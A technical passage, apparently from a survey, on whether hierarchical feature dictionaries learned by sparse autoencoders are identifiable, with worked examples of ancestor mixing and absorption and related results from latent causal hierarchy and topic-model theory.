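The team constructed these signals to follow the tree exactly. In Som and Schniter's comparison on photographs, which follow the tree only roughly, the gain over ordinary greedy search was small.

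A language model's activation vector has a fixed length, so if the theory applied, the benefit would be recovering more active features from the same vector.

### The cost of the projection

The team's implementation finds subtrees by sorting the coefficients and then adding whole branches according to their average size, which takes time proportional to N log N. The tree version was slower than ordinary CoSaMP in most settings, but at 3K measurements the times were similar because the tree version needed fewer iterations.

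Growing one tree step by step cannot always give the best subtree of every size. Suppose the root has a squared coefficient of 1 and two children with squares of 16 and 0, and the second child has one child with a square of 100. The best subtree of two nodes contains the root and the 16, but the best subtree of three nodes contains the root, the 0 and the 100. Dynamic programming solves the problem exactly for every size. For each node, it stores the best total for every possible number of nodes below it, then combines these lists at the node's parent. On a binary tree, this takes roughly N × K steps.

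If the user sets a penalty per active atom instead of K, one pass finds the subtree in time proportional to N, but the subtree's size is hard to predict from the penalty.

According to *Quantitative recovery conditions for tree-based compressed sensing* (2016), tree-based CoSaMP also has recovery guarantees when it computes each projection only to a given accuracy. But any method has to read all N coefficients, so an approximation can save at most a factor of about K over the exact method. With 16,384 atoms and K = 50, an exact projection takes about 800,000 steps. Step 1 of the algorithm takes 33 million multiplications for activation vectors with 2,000 entries, so a faster projection would save little time overall. Approximation is more useful with wavelets, where a fast transform can replace the multiplication by a full matrix.

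### When the dictionary or the tree is wrong

All these theorems assume the correct dictionary, and the structured ones also assume the correct groups or tree. Small errors in the tree do limited harm. If the true code needs a few more than K nodes, the tree algorithm's error bound grows in proportion to what the best subtree of K nodes leaves out. If the code is unrelated to the tree, the guarantee again requires about K log(N/K) measurements, and it ensures only a result comparable to the best rooted subtree of K nodes, which may fit poorly.

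An error in the dictionary is harder to notice, because recovery can succeed even with the wrong atoms. Both dictionaries from the original dog example satisfy the L1 condition, one because its atoms p, c₁ and c₂ are orthogonal, and the absorbed one because it uses only one atom per dog. With low noise and a small λ, the L1 penalty therefore finds the correct support for whichever dictionary the user supplies, including the one in which "dog" is inactive for labradors.

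Adding the correct tree to the absorbed dictionary can hide the absorption. With the L2 tree norm, weights of 1 and λ = 0.1, a labrador's code has a "dog" coefficient of 0.24 and a "labrador" coefficient of 1.05, while other breeds have a "dog" coefficient of 0.9. The "dog" atom is now active on every dog, as the hull theorem predicts, but the "labrador" atom still contains the "dog" direction. The 0.24 only makes up for the shrinkage of the "labrador" coefficient, and it disappears as λ approaches zero.

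## What a tree prior fixes and leaves free when the dictionary is learned

The recovery guarantees assume that the dictionary is known. When its atoms are learned too, a tree prior has to help determine their directions as well as the supports. Uniqueness theorems for flat dictionaries show why a hierarchy makes this difficult, and a short calculation shows how much the tree leaves undetermined.

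### Finding atoms where subspaces meet

Uniqueness proofs for flat dictionaries first match subspaces, then single atoms. In Hillar and Sommer's proof, many data points share each support of k atoms. A second dictionary that fits the same data has only finitely many supports, so some k independent points from the first support must also share a support in the second. The two sets of k atoms then span the same subspace. When this holds for every support, each atom lies where several subspaces meet, so the two dictionaries can differ only in the order and scale of their atoms. One version of the theorem uses the same codes for every dictionary and requires k × (m choose k)² of them, where m is the number of atoms. For 16,384 atoms and k = 2, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ codes.

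*Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* shows that far fewer points are enough when the atoms are linearly independent. With r atoms and at most k active per data point, on the order of r³/(r − k)² points are enough if they are well spread over the subspaces that r − 1 atoms span. The spread can matter more than the number. With three atoms and two active per point, the subspaces are planes. Nine points with three on each plane can fit two different dictionaries, but in another example nine points split 4, 3 and 2 across the planes determine a single dictionary.

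In the dog example, if the coefficients vary, labrador tokens span the plane of the atoms p and c₁, and poodle tokens span the plane of p and c₂. These planes meet along p, so the data determine the parent's direction. Finding c₁ the same way would require the plane of c₁ and c₂, but no labrador or poodle token lies in that plane, because each one includes the parent. So the data determine only that the "labrador" atom lies somewhere in the plane of p and c₁.

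*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* states this requirement for general supports. For every atom, the supports that contain it must have only that atom in common. Very few supports can be enough. If nine atoms form a 3 × 3 grid, the three rows and three columns meet the requirement, because each atom is the only one in both its row and its column. In a tree, however, every support that contains "labrador" also contains "dog", so "labrador" fails the requirement, as does every other atom that has a parent.

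The theorem shows only that the condition is sufficient, so this failure doesn't prove that the dictionary is ambiguous. The next calculation does.

### Mixing a child with its ancestors

Let T be a square matrix with one row and one column per atom. It has ones on the diagonal, and its other entries T_jk can be nonzero only where atom j is an ancestor of atom k. Such a matrix always has an inverse, so

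Dα = (DT)(T⁻¹α).

The new dictionary DT and the new code T⁻¹α reconstruct every data point exactly as before. For the chain "animal", "dog", "labrador", the new atoms are

- animal
- dog + s × animal
- labrador + t × animal + u × dog,

where s, t and u can be any numbers. The inverse T⁻¹ has nonzero entries only in the same positions as T, so the new code can change a coefficient only if the atom is an ancestor of an active atom. The original support already contains all those ancestors. The new code therefore stays within the same rooted subtree, and the tree rule can't exclude it unless a coefficient happens to cancel to exactly zero.

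Suppose two labrador tokens have the vectors 2p + c₁ and p + 3c₁. If the child atom becomes c₁ + 0.5p, their codes change from (2, 1) and (1, 3) to (1.5, 1) and (−0.5, 3). Both atoms are still active on both tokens.

Each pair of an ancestor and a descendant adds one free number. A binary tree with seven nodes has ten: two nodes have one ancestor each, and four have two each. A "starts with S" atom with 4,000 children adds 4,000. The same calculation works for features with several parents under strong heredity, since their supports also contain every ancestor.

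The tree fixes the rest if the atoms are linearly independent, the coefficients vary freely and the data include enough examples of every rooted subtree. By the argument about subspaces, any other dictionary that obeys the same tree and uses no more atoms per data point can then differ from the original only by ancestor mixing, rescaling and swaps of branches with the same shape. The data therefore determine the direction of the root and the subspace that each atom spans with its ancestors. They also determine, up to scale, the part of each child that is orthogonal to all its ancestors, but not how much of each ancestor the child contains.

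Knowing every support exactly would still not determine that amount. *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization* (Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval, 2021) separates identifying the supports from identifying the values once the supports are known. It writes the data as a sum of contributions, one per atom, and gives a condition under which the visible entries of each contribution determine the hidden ones. On a token where "dog" is the only active atom, its direction is visible. On a labrador token, "labrador" contributes to the same entries, so the size of the "dog" coefficient is hidden. The coefficient could be recovered from an entry of the activation vector where "labrador" is known to be zero and "dog" is not, but learned atoms rarely have known zeros.

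A similar ambiguity arises in educational testing. Gu and Xu (2019), in *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models*, study tests where some skills are prerequisites for others. In their main model, students who have all the skills a question requires are more likely to answer it correctly. If addition is a prerequisite for multiplication, a question that requires only multiplication and one that requires both divide the students in the same way. Gu and Xu prove conditions under which the answers determine the prerequisites and the skills each question requires, but no answers could show whether a question requires only multiplication or both skills.

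### When the parent is free too

The parent's direction can also become ambiguous. Suppose every coefficient is 0 or 1 and every dog token is about exactly one breed. For any vector v,

p + cᵢ = (p + v) + (cᵢ − v),

so we can add v to the parent and subtract it from every child. With activation vectors of 2,000 entries, this leaves 2,000 free numbers. A penalty will choose among these dictionaries, but not necessarily in favor of the original. With two breeds and v = (c₁ + c₂)/2, the parent becomes the average dog. The L2 tree norm of a labrador, with all weights 1 and atoms of length 1, then falls from 2.41 to 2.12.

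Tokens about dogs of no particular breed remove this freedom, because p appears alone in them. Binary coefficients also prevent partial absorption, since the atom c₁ + 0.5p would make the labrador vector p + c₁ + 0.5p instead of p + c₁. The tree constraint rules out full absorption, which would need "labrador" to be active without "dog", so the parent–child rule helps identify the dictionary in this setting.

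There is still a finite choice of dictionaries. The labrador vector p + c₁ could serve as the parent, with −c₁ as the child for other dogs and c₂ − c₁ as the child for poodles. Suppose 10% of tokens are about other dogs and 5% about each breed. The intended dictionary then uses an average of 0.30 active atoms per token and the alternative uses 0.35, so the intended one is sparser. If labradors were more common than other dogs, the alternative would be sparser. The larger problem is that this approach assumes binary codes, while the strength of a feature in a real activation vector usually varies.

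### Assumptions about the coefficients

Varying coefficients can themselves provide evidence. Let a and b be the coefficients of "dog" and "labrador" on labrador tokens. If the child atom takes on t times the parent, the new "dog" coefficient is a − tb, and its covariance with b is

cov(a, b) − t var(b).

If a and b are uncorrelated and b varies, the new coefficients are uncorrelated only at t = 0. The same argument works for a whole tree when the coefficients are uncorrelated within each support. A spike-and-slab tree prior with independent slabs includes this assumption, so it can identify atoms that the tree rule alone does not determine.

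Assuming that the coefficients are uncorrelated still gives a single answer when they are correlated, but that answer is wrong. For example, if the context affects how strongly both "dog" and "labrador" are active, their coefficients will be positively correlated. If their covariance is 0.3 var(b), where b is the "labrador" coefficient, requiring uncorrelated coefficients adds 0.3 times the "dog" direction to the learned "labrador" direction.

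*Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) proves a more general result of this kind. The supports can follow almost any pattern, including a hierarchy, as long as every set of three atoms is active together on some share of the data. Topics that can occur together may meet this condition, but "labrador" and "poodle" don't if they exclude each other. The result also requires that the coefficients be independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and that small sets of atoms be close to orthogonal. The paper also constructs a case in which every pair of atoms occurs together but the dictionary is not identifiable.

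The signs of the coefficients matter for the L1 penalty as well. In *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, Wu and Yu (2018) study dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions, random supports and Gaussian coefficients. If the absolute cosine between any two atoms is at most μ, the true dictionary is a local minimum of the average L1 penalty for up to on the order of 1/μ² active atoms.

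Their theorem excludes hierarchies, but signed coefficients can also keep a child atom from absorbing its parent's direction in a hierarchy. Suppose the atoms for "dog" (p) and "labrador" (c₁) are orthogonal and both active, with independent standard normal coefficients. Replacing c₁ with c₁ + 0.5p, scaled to length 1, raises the average L1 penalty from 1.60 to 1.78. When both coefficients are always 1, the same change lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.62. Absorption under L1 therefore depends on the coefficients having the same sign as well as on the hierarchy, and most SAEs meet the sign condition because they allow only nonnegative coefficients.

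Requiring nonnegative coefficients limits absorption by bounding t from above. The new "dog" coefficient a − tb must not fall below zero, so t cannot exceed the smallest ratio of a to b on any labrador token. For the vectors 2p + c₁ and p + 3c₁, this limit is 1/3. When the two coefficients are always equal, the limit is 1, which allows full absorption. The constraint does not limit negative values of t, because they only increase the "dog" coefficient.

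The L1 penalty pushes t up to the limit, so the penalty and the constraint together recover the true child only if some labrador tokens contain almost none of the "dog" direction. Some causal and topic models assume similar pure examples. A strict hierarchy allows such tokens but gives no reason to expect them.

### Orthogonal children

Requiring every child atom to be orthogonal to all its ancestors also removes the freedom. If we start from any dictionary that fits the tree, go down each branch, and subtract from every atom its projection onto its ancestors, we always get the same dictionary, up to scale.

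This convention helps detect parents. If p has length 1 and every other active atom is orthogonal to it, the coefficient of p is pᵀx, which doesn't fall when "labrador" becomes active. But since we can make the children orthogonal in this way for any data that fit the tree, a good fit is no evidence that the model's own features are orthogonal. If the true "labrador" feature were c₁ + 0.3p, the method would still return c₁ and add 0.3 times the "labrador" coefficient to the "dog" coefficient.

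The evidence has to come from outside dictionary learning. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the vectors of parent and child concepts from WordNet. Their average cosine is about 0.72, and the difference between child and parent is almost orthogonal to the parent at every layer. This is close to the running example, where the labrador vector p + c₁ has a cosine of 0.71 with p, and c₁ is orthogonal to p.

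Measurements like these can be misleading if researchers compute a parent's vector as the mean of its children's vectors. The children's differences from that mean add up to zero, so their inner products with the parent average exactly zero in any model.

Park and colleagues earlier argued for orthogonal concept directions based on the function that a hierarchical representation should serve. Nava and Wyart instead derive hierarchical geometry from how often words occur near each other. They conclude that the geometry is real and robust but doesn't require the directions to be exactly orthogonal. So exact orthogonality is a reasonable approximation, but it has weaker support than the hierarchy itself.

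Whether two features are orthogonal also depends on the inner product used to measure angles. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the training objective does not determine the ordinary inner product between activation vectors. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation vector and a vector for that word. Applying an invertible matrix to every activation vector and its inverse transpose to every word vector leaves all the scores unchanged, but it can change the angles between activation vectors. For example, a matrix that leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (0.5, 1) reduces the angle between them from 90° to about 63°. The paper nevertheless finds that unrelated concepts are often nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product and gives reasons why training might produce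 this, though the result doesn't directly cover a parent and its child.

### Letting the penalty decide

If none of these assumptions is made, the penalty settles the choice. Take p = (1, 0) as fixed and x = (1, 1) as the data point. Let the child atom have length 1 and lean toward the parent by an angle θ, so that it points along (t, 1) with t = tan θ. The exact code then has a parent coefficient of 1 − t and a child coefficient of √(1 + t²). With a weight of 1 on the parent's group and w on the child's, the L2 tree norm is

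√((1 − t)² + 1 + t²) + w√(1 + t²).

For w = 1, the minimum is at t = 0.31, a tilt of about 17°, as in the earlier comparison of the L2 and L∞ norms. Raising w to 3 reduces the tilt to about 10°, and raising it to 10 reduces it to about 4°. No finite weight removes the tilt, because the first term falls as the parent's coefficient shrinks, while the second rises only in proportion to t² near zero.

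The tilt also depends on the data point. The table gives the best angle for x = (a, 1), where a is the strength of the parent relative to the child.

| Parent's strength a | Tilt with w = 1 | Tilt with w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 9° | 5° |
| 1 | 17° | 10° |
| 2 | 29° | 14° |

In every entry, the true child is orthogonal to its parent. The learned angle depends on the feature strengths and on a weight the user chose, so it does not measure the child's direction.

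### Identifying or choosing

These results may show either that the prior identifies the dictionary, because the combined objective may have only one best solution, or that it only chooses one of many dictionaries that explain the data equally well. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) provides a way to distinguish the two readings.

In their framework, a model consists of a distribution of codes and a map from codes to data. Whether the data identify a model depends on the model, the class of models under consideration, and which differences count as harmless. Their main theorem compares the set of transformations that turn one allowed distribution of codes into another with the set that an allowed change in the map can undo. Under some technical conditions, the data identify the model if every transformation that belongs to both sets is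 harmless.

For flat dictionaries, Squires and Ravikumar assume that every support up to size s can occur and that the spark exceeds 2s. Under these assumptions, only reordering and rescaling remain in both sets. They note that the usual class of SAE models lacks this guarantee because it includes neither assumption.

Under the parent–child rule, every ancestor mixing belongs to both sets, apart from exact cancellations. We can then obtain a uniqueness result in three ways. We can count ancestor mixing as harmless, so that the tree can identify the dictionary up to such mixing. We can restrict the codes, for example to independent coefficients within each support. Or we can restrict the dictionary, for example to orthogonal children. A penalty leaves both sets unchanged and ranks the dictionaries that remain, so it does none of these three things.

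The second reading is therefore right for the amount of parent in each child, unless an additional assumption about the features is true. Some such assumptions are easier to check than others. One parent and one child can always be made orthogonal, or their coefficients uncorrelated, but the coefficients usually can't be made fully independent. Any dependence that remains between them would therefore be evidence against a prior that assumes independence.

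Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, also study what can be recovered when the data don't determine the whole model. For nonlinear models, they prove that hidden variables shared by two groups of measurements can be separated from those that affect only one group. This resembles separating what a labrador shares with other dogs from what is specific to it. But their structure concerns which hidden variables affect which measurements, while the hierarchy concerns which features are active together. If every feature affects every entry of an activation vector, all groups of entries share the same hidden variables, so the theorem can't separate any of them.

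### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, researchers often check whether repeated training gives the same result. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability this way and shows that the atoms and the codes need separate checks. The paper proves that for some dictionaries, two equally accurate encoders can use the same dictionary but activate different atoms on a nonzero share of the inputs. For example, if a dictionary contains p, c₁ and their normalized sum, one encoder can represent a labrador with the first two atoms and another with the third.

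Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs with low reconstruction error have nearly the same atoms and codes if the atoms in any two observed supports are together close to orthogonal and the codes are varied enough. A hierarchy again fails the second condition, which requires that for each atom, some two supports share only that atom. Any two supports that contain "labrador" also share "dog".

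Their training method penalizes the squared cosines between atoms that have large coefficients on the same input. When "dog" and "labrador" are both active, this penalty is lowest if their atoms are orthogonal, so it pushes the dictionary toward the convention in which a child atom is orthogonal to its parent.

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, and matched the atoms from different runs. The overlap below is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

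| Data and SAE | Average cosine of matched atoms | Overlap of supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M, negative coefficients allowed | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-160M, plus the cosine penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-160M, plus a multistep encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Random artificial data, all three changes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With all three changes, the method worked almost perfectly on artificial data with random supports. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions but the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues attribute this mainly to optimization difficulties. The experiment doesn't show how much hierarchy contributes.

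An overlap of 0.40 is a serious problem for a hierarchy because the parent–child rule concerns which atoms are active. Two SAEs with similar atoms can differ in whether "dog" is active on a labrador token, and therefore in whether "dog" is the parent. Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that the atoms are correct, because every run with the L2 tree norm and equal weights could tilt the "labrador" atom by the same 17°.

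## Hierarchies proved recoverable in causal models and topic models

A tree rule alone doesn't determine how much of its parent each child atom contains. Theorems about causal models and topic models give conditions under which a hidden hierarchy can be recovered from data, and these conditions suggest what a dictionary would need. In a causal model, hidden variables cause the observed ones, and some hidden variables cause other hidden ones. In a topic model, each document mixes a few topics, and each topic assigns a probability to every word.

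The word "parent" has a weaker meaning in most causal models. A causal parent influences its child, but the child doesn't have to be zero when the parent is.

### A hidden parent in four covariances

Suppose a hidden variable L with variance 1 causes four observed variables,

Xᵢ = bᵢL + εᵢ,

where the noise terms εᵢ are independent of L and of one another. The covariance of Xᵢ and Xⱼ is then bᵢbⱼ. Four variables have six covariances, which form three products that each use all four variables. With one hidden parent, all three products equal b₁b₂b₃b₄. These equalities are the tetrad conditions, which the psychologist Charles Spearman studied in the 1920s.

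Now suppose that X₁ and X₂ have one hidden parent, X₃ and X₄ have another, and the two parents have a correlation of 0.5. With b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the products are:

| Product of covariances | One hidden parent | Two hidden parents |
|---|---|---|
| cov(X₁, X₂) × cov(X₃, X₄) | 2 × 12 = 24 | 2 × 12 = 24 |
| cov(X₁, X₃) × cov(X₂, X₄) | 3 × 8 = 24 | 1.5 × 4 = 6 |
| cov(X₁, X₄) × cov(X₂, X₃) | 4 × 6 = 24 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

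The unequal product in the last column shows which variables belong together. The calculation needs no measurement of either parent.

The rank of a matrix of covariances gives the same information. With two hidden parents, the covariances of X₁ and X₂ with X₃ and X₄ form the rows (1.5, 2) and (3, 4). The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. The covariances of X₁ and X₃ with X₂ and X₄ form the rows (2, 2) and (3, 12), which are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2.

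*Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (Huang et al., 2022) uses a general form of this rule, in which the rank of the covariance matrix between two groups of observed variables equals the smallest number of hidden variables that account for all the dependence between the groups. The rule assumes that low ranks come from the causal graph and not from coefficients that happen to cancel.

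### Linear hierarchies

*Learning loopy graphical models with latent variables* (2012) restates the classical result that the groupings of all sets of four observed variables are enough to recover a whole hidden tree.

*Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010) gives two conditions, which go back to Judea Pearl, under which the simplest tree that explains the observed distribution is unique up to renaming the variables or their values. Every hidden variable must have at least three neighbors in the tree, and no two variables joined by an edge may be independent or perfectly dependent.

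Their algorithm builds the tree from the bottom. For Gaussian variables, it uses the fact that correlations multiply along a path. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have correlations of 0.8 and 0.4 with their shared hidden parent:

1. X₁ correlates twice as strongly as X₂ with every other observed variable. This constant ratio reveals that they are siblings.
2. Their own correlation is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Multiplying it by the ratio gives 0.64, whose square root, 0.8, is the correlation of X₁ with the hidden parent.
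3. The parent's correlations with all other variables follow by division. The algorithm then treats the parent as observed and repeats the procedure one level up.

Choi and colleagues also require, in the discrete case, that all variables have the same number of values. Without such a limit, one hidden variable with 2ᵐ values could reproduce any distribution of m binary variables, so a flat model could always match a hierarchy's distribution.

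The recovered tree has no root. In the four-variable example, either hidden variable could cause the other without changing any covariance. The method finds which variables are close to each other, but not which one is more general.

Edge directions can also be recovered when the noise is non-Gaussian. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Linear Non-Gaussian Latent Hierarchical Structure*, prove that the whole graph, including edge directions, is identifiable if every hidden variable has at least three neighbors and two pure children. A pure child has only one parent and may itself be hidden.

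Their test checks for a weighted sum that cancels the hidden parent. For X₁ = L + ε₁ and X₂ = 2L + ε₂, the sum 2X₁ − X₂ equals 2ε₁ − ε₂, which doesn't contain L and is therefore independent of all variables outside the pair. When one hidden variable causes another, a similar sum is independent of the remaining variables only if the assumed causal order is right. This method can't determine the order of Gaussian variables, because uncorrelated sums of them are always independent.

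In simulations of four graphs, the method recovered the wrong structure in 10% to 30% of runs with 1,000 samples, and in none with 10,000. However, the search's worst-case running time grows with the factorial of the number of observed variables.

Xie and colleagues also tested their method on a graph that violated their condition because two of its hidden variables had only two neighbors each. The method returned a smaller graph without those variables. It would likewise omit an intermediate category with one parent and one child.

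Huang and colleagues allow several hidden parents to act together. Roughly, k hidden parents need k + 1 pure children and k + 1 other neighbors. Without the non-Gaussian assumption, the method recovers the graph only up to Markov equivalence, so some arrows could point either way without changing which variables are independent given others. *Some General Identification Results for Linear Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure* (2023) later relaxed the tree, triangle and non-Gaussian restrictions for linear models.

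### Pure children in nonlinear models

Pure children also help identify hidden variables in nonlinear models. If two hidden variables have exactly the same children, every observed variable that depends on one also depends on the other, and their effects can't be separated without further assumptions. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires at least two pure children for every hidden variable. It also requires that the observed variables together preserve all the hidden information, that the functions be smooth and sufficiently varied, and that no sibling cause another, even indirectly.

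The proof starts by separating one observed variable from all the rest. Any information the two sides share must come from that variable's parent or parents. A model recovers this shared information if it reproduces the joint distribution and has one component for what is shared and one for what is private to each side. The procedure then merges duplicates, splits combinations of several parents, and repeats the step on the recovered variables until it reaches the top of the hierarchy.

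Under the theorem, the method recovers the graph and each hidden variable up to an invertible map. If a hidden variable is a single number a, the method may return a³ or 5 − 2a, which contain the same information as a, but not a mixture of a and another hidden variable. If a hidden variable has several components, such as a dog's size and coat length, the method may mix those components in any invertible way.

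The result separates the variables but does not determine their zero points or scales, so it is weaker than recovering an atom and its coefficient. For example, under the map 5 − 2a, an inactive feature has the value 5, and a stronger feature has a lower value.

In simulations, the recovered shared variable explained 83% to 93% of the variation in the true one. A method that wrongly assumed each side alone contained all the shared information reached 67%. On a personality test with about 19,500 responses per question, the first level of the learned hierarchy grouped questions by the trait they were designed to measure, although some questions remained outside the hierarchy.

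A dictionary of implied features violates the condition on siblings. In the running example, "dog" affects whether "labrador" is active, and both affect the activation vector x, so the graph contains the triangle dog → labrador, labrador → x and dog → x. Kong and colleagues point out that the direct and indirect effects in such a triangle are hard to tell apart without restricting the functions. Ancestor mixing is a linear case of this problem.

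### Discrete concepts

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, study images generated by discrete concepts and continuous attributes such as lighting. The proof has three steps:

1. For each combination of the lowest-level concepts, varying the continuous attributes traces out a connected set of images. Because the image determines all the hidden variables, these sets never meet, so the data reveal which combination produced each image.
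2. The individual concepts can then be separated if none affects only a subset of the observed variables that another affects.
3. For the levels above, a table of joint probabilities replaces the covariance matrix. If a binary hidden variable explains all the dependence between two groups, their table is a sum of two nonnegative tables of rank 1. The smallest number of such tables, called the nonnegative rank, counts the hidden states that separate the groups.

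The lowest-level concepts are identifiable up to reordering and renaming their values. The graph above them is identifiable up to Markov equivalence, after merging variables that these ranks can't distinguish. On nine artificial graphs, the method's F1 scores were 0.93 to 0.98, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for an earlier method that could not handle higher-level hidden variables.

The theorem also requires every combination of concept values to have positive probability. This rules out a strict parent–child rule, which gives "labrador without dog" a probability of zero. Replacing the separate features with one variable whose values are "no dog", "other dog", "labrador" and "poodle" would avoid the violation, but it would turn the hierarchy into a flat list of categories, just as absorption does.

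Weak features are another difficulty for the proof. Its first step requires the set of activation vectors with a "dog" feature to be separate from the set without one, but the two sets touch if the coefficient of "dog" can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Causal minimality in generative models

In *Beyond the Black Box* (December 2025), Kong, Xie and colleagues extended this work to models that generate images and text. Their principle of causal minimality is that the simplest causal model that explains the data is the true one. They also reverse the usual causal arrows, so that a general concept is an effect of its more specific parts. For example, wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right arrangement produce "bicycle".

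For images, minimality means sparse connections. Every specific concept must contribute to some set of general concepts that have only that specific concept in common. "Wheel" meets this condition if it contributes to "car" and "bicycle" and these share no other part. The other conditions are that images preserve the information in the concepts, that the densities are smooth, and that specific concepts respond differently enough to changes in the general ones.

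The proof starts at the top of the hierarchy. The text that accompanies each image influences the most general visual concepts in varied ways, and this variation reveals the subspaces that each influence affects. The proof isolates single concepts where several subspaces intersect, then uses them as the known influences for the next level down. The theorem recovers each component separately, up to an invertible map, provided that the learned model connects each concept to no more parts than the true model does.

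A tree of breeds fails the sparsity condition because "labrador" and "poodle" both contribute only to "dog", so no set of general concepts shares only "labrador". The condition would hold if each specific concept also belonged to a different combination of other general concepts, but then the graph would no longer be a tree.

For text, a second theorem works upward from the tokens. It merges states of the lower-level concepts that lead to the same predictions about the rest of the text, keeping the fewest states that preserve this information.

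To apply the theory, the team trained SAEs with a fixed number of active latents on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. They treated three stages of this process as levels of the hierarchy and linked the latents with a standard causal discovery algorithm. At the noisiest stage, the most active latent affected 53% of the image on average, compared with 27% at the least noisy stage. The latents were also useful for editing images. For example, one controlled a cat's whole face and another changed only its eyes.

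These results support a progression from coarse to fine features, but they don't test the conditions for uniqueness. The SAEs limit how many latents are active on each input, whereas the theorem limits how many specific concepts each general concept depends on. A dictionary can have few active latents per input and still have a dense graph. The team also chose the levels in advance. For the language model Gemma-2-2b-it, they divided each text into three parts to assign the levels, treating later tokens as more abstract.

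### Anchor words in topic models

Topic models have a simple condition for uniqueness, called separability. *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* by David Donoho and Victoria Stodden (2003) applies it to images composed of parts, where every part must have a pixel that no other part uses. The paper also requires all combinations of parts to occur, which a hierarchy forbids.

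In *Learning Topic Models* (2012), Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra applied separability to text without requiring all combinations. Each topic must have an anchor word, which has a reasonably high probability in that topic and zero probability in all others. Topics may be correlated, but their proportions must vary enough across documents that no topic's pattern is a linear combination of the others'. *Beyond the Black Box* groups this condition with pure observed children, because an anchor word is a pure child of its topic.

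Suppose a corpus has three topics, "sport", "tennis" and "football", whose anchor words are "athlete", "racket" and "goalkeeper". Each topic gives its anchor word a probability of 0.8 and the shared word "match" a probability of 0.2. A third of the documents use only the "sport" topic. Another third draw half their words from "sport" and half from "tennis", and the rest do the same with "sport" and "football". The table shows the probability of a second word from the same document, given the first.

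| First word | Athlete | Racket | Goalkeeper | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Racket | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Goalkeeper | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Match | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

An anchor word reveals the topic it came from, so its row describes a single topic. Every other row is a weighted average of the anchor rows. A practical version of the algorithm, which Arora and another group of colleagues published in 2013, uses this geometry:

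1. Count how often each pair of words occurs in the same document, and divide each row of counts by its total.
2. Find the rows at the corners of the set, here "athlete", "racket" and "goalkeeper". The algorithm repeatedly picks the row farthest from the space spanned by those already chosen.
3. Write each remaining row as a weighted average of the corners. The weights for "match" are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which are the probabilities that an occurrence of "match" came from each topic.
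4. Use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each word in each topic. "Match" makes up 20% of all words, and two thirds of these occurrences come from "sport", which supplies two thirds of all words. Its probability in "sport" is therefore 0.2.

With enough documents, the algorithm recovers the topics up to their order. It needs no tree.

### Whether a general topic has an anchor word

The word "athlete" can be an anchor for the "sport" topic even though it appears in articles about tennis, as long as those occurrences come from the "sport" topic. The "tennis" topic itself must therefore give "athlete" a probability of zero.

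If a subtopic instead contains its parent's vocabulary, the general topic loses its anchor. Suppose the "tennis" topic gives "athlete" and "racket" a probability of 0.4 each and "match" 0.2, and the "football" topic does the same with "goalkeeper" in place of "racket". With this absorption, each document can use a single topic and still have exactly the same word probabilities as before.

The anchor-word algorithm can't distinguish these two sets of topics, because the word counts are identical. It returns the version in which "athlete" belongs only to "sport", whichever version is true. Separability removes the ancestor-mixing freedom, but the answer is correct only if "athlete" has zero probability in the subtopics.

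The data can sometimes refute the assumption. If a general topic has no anchor, several of its most typical words will usually form separate corners, leaving more corners than topics. This doesn't happen in the example because "athlete" is the only word typical of "sport".

An anchor word is also not enough if the topic proportions never vary. Without the documents about sport in general, the "athlete" row would be (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the average of the "racket" and "goalkeeper" rows, so it would no longer be a corner and the algorithm could not find it. Documents about sport in general have the same role as tokens about dogs of no particular breed, which fix the parent's direction.

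### A prior over topic trees

In *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies*, David Blei, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Jordan (2010) instead used a prior that generates the tree along with the documents. Each document starts at the root and moves down one level at a time. At each step it moves to an existing child with probability proportional to the number of earlier documents that went there, or to a new child with probability proportional to a parameter γ. Each of its words then comes from one of the topics along its path.

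If three documents are assigned to one child and one to another, the next document goes to those children with probabilities 3/5 and 1/5 at γ = 1, and to a new child with probability 1/5. For 1,000 documents, the expected number of children of the root under the prior is about 7 at γ = 1 and about 47 at γ = 10. A second setting controls how many words each topic uses. Smaller values favor topics with fewer words, so the model needs more topics to explain the same documents.

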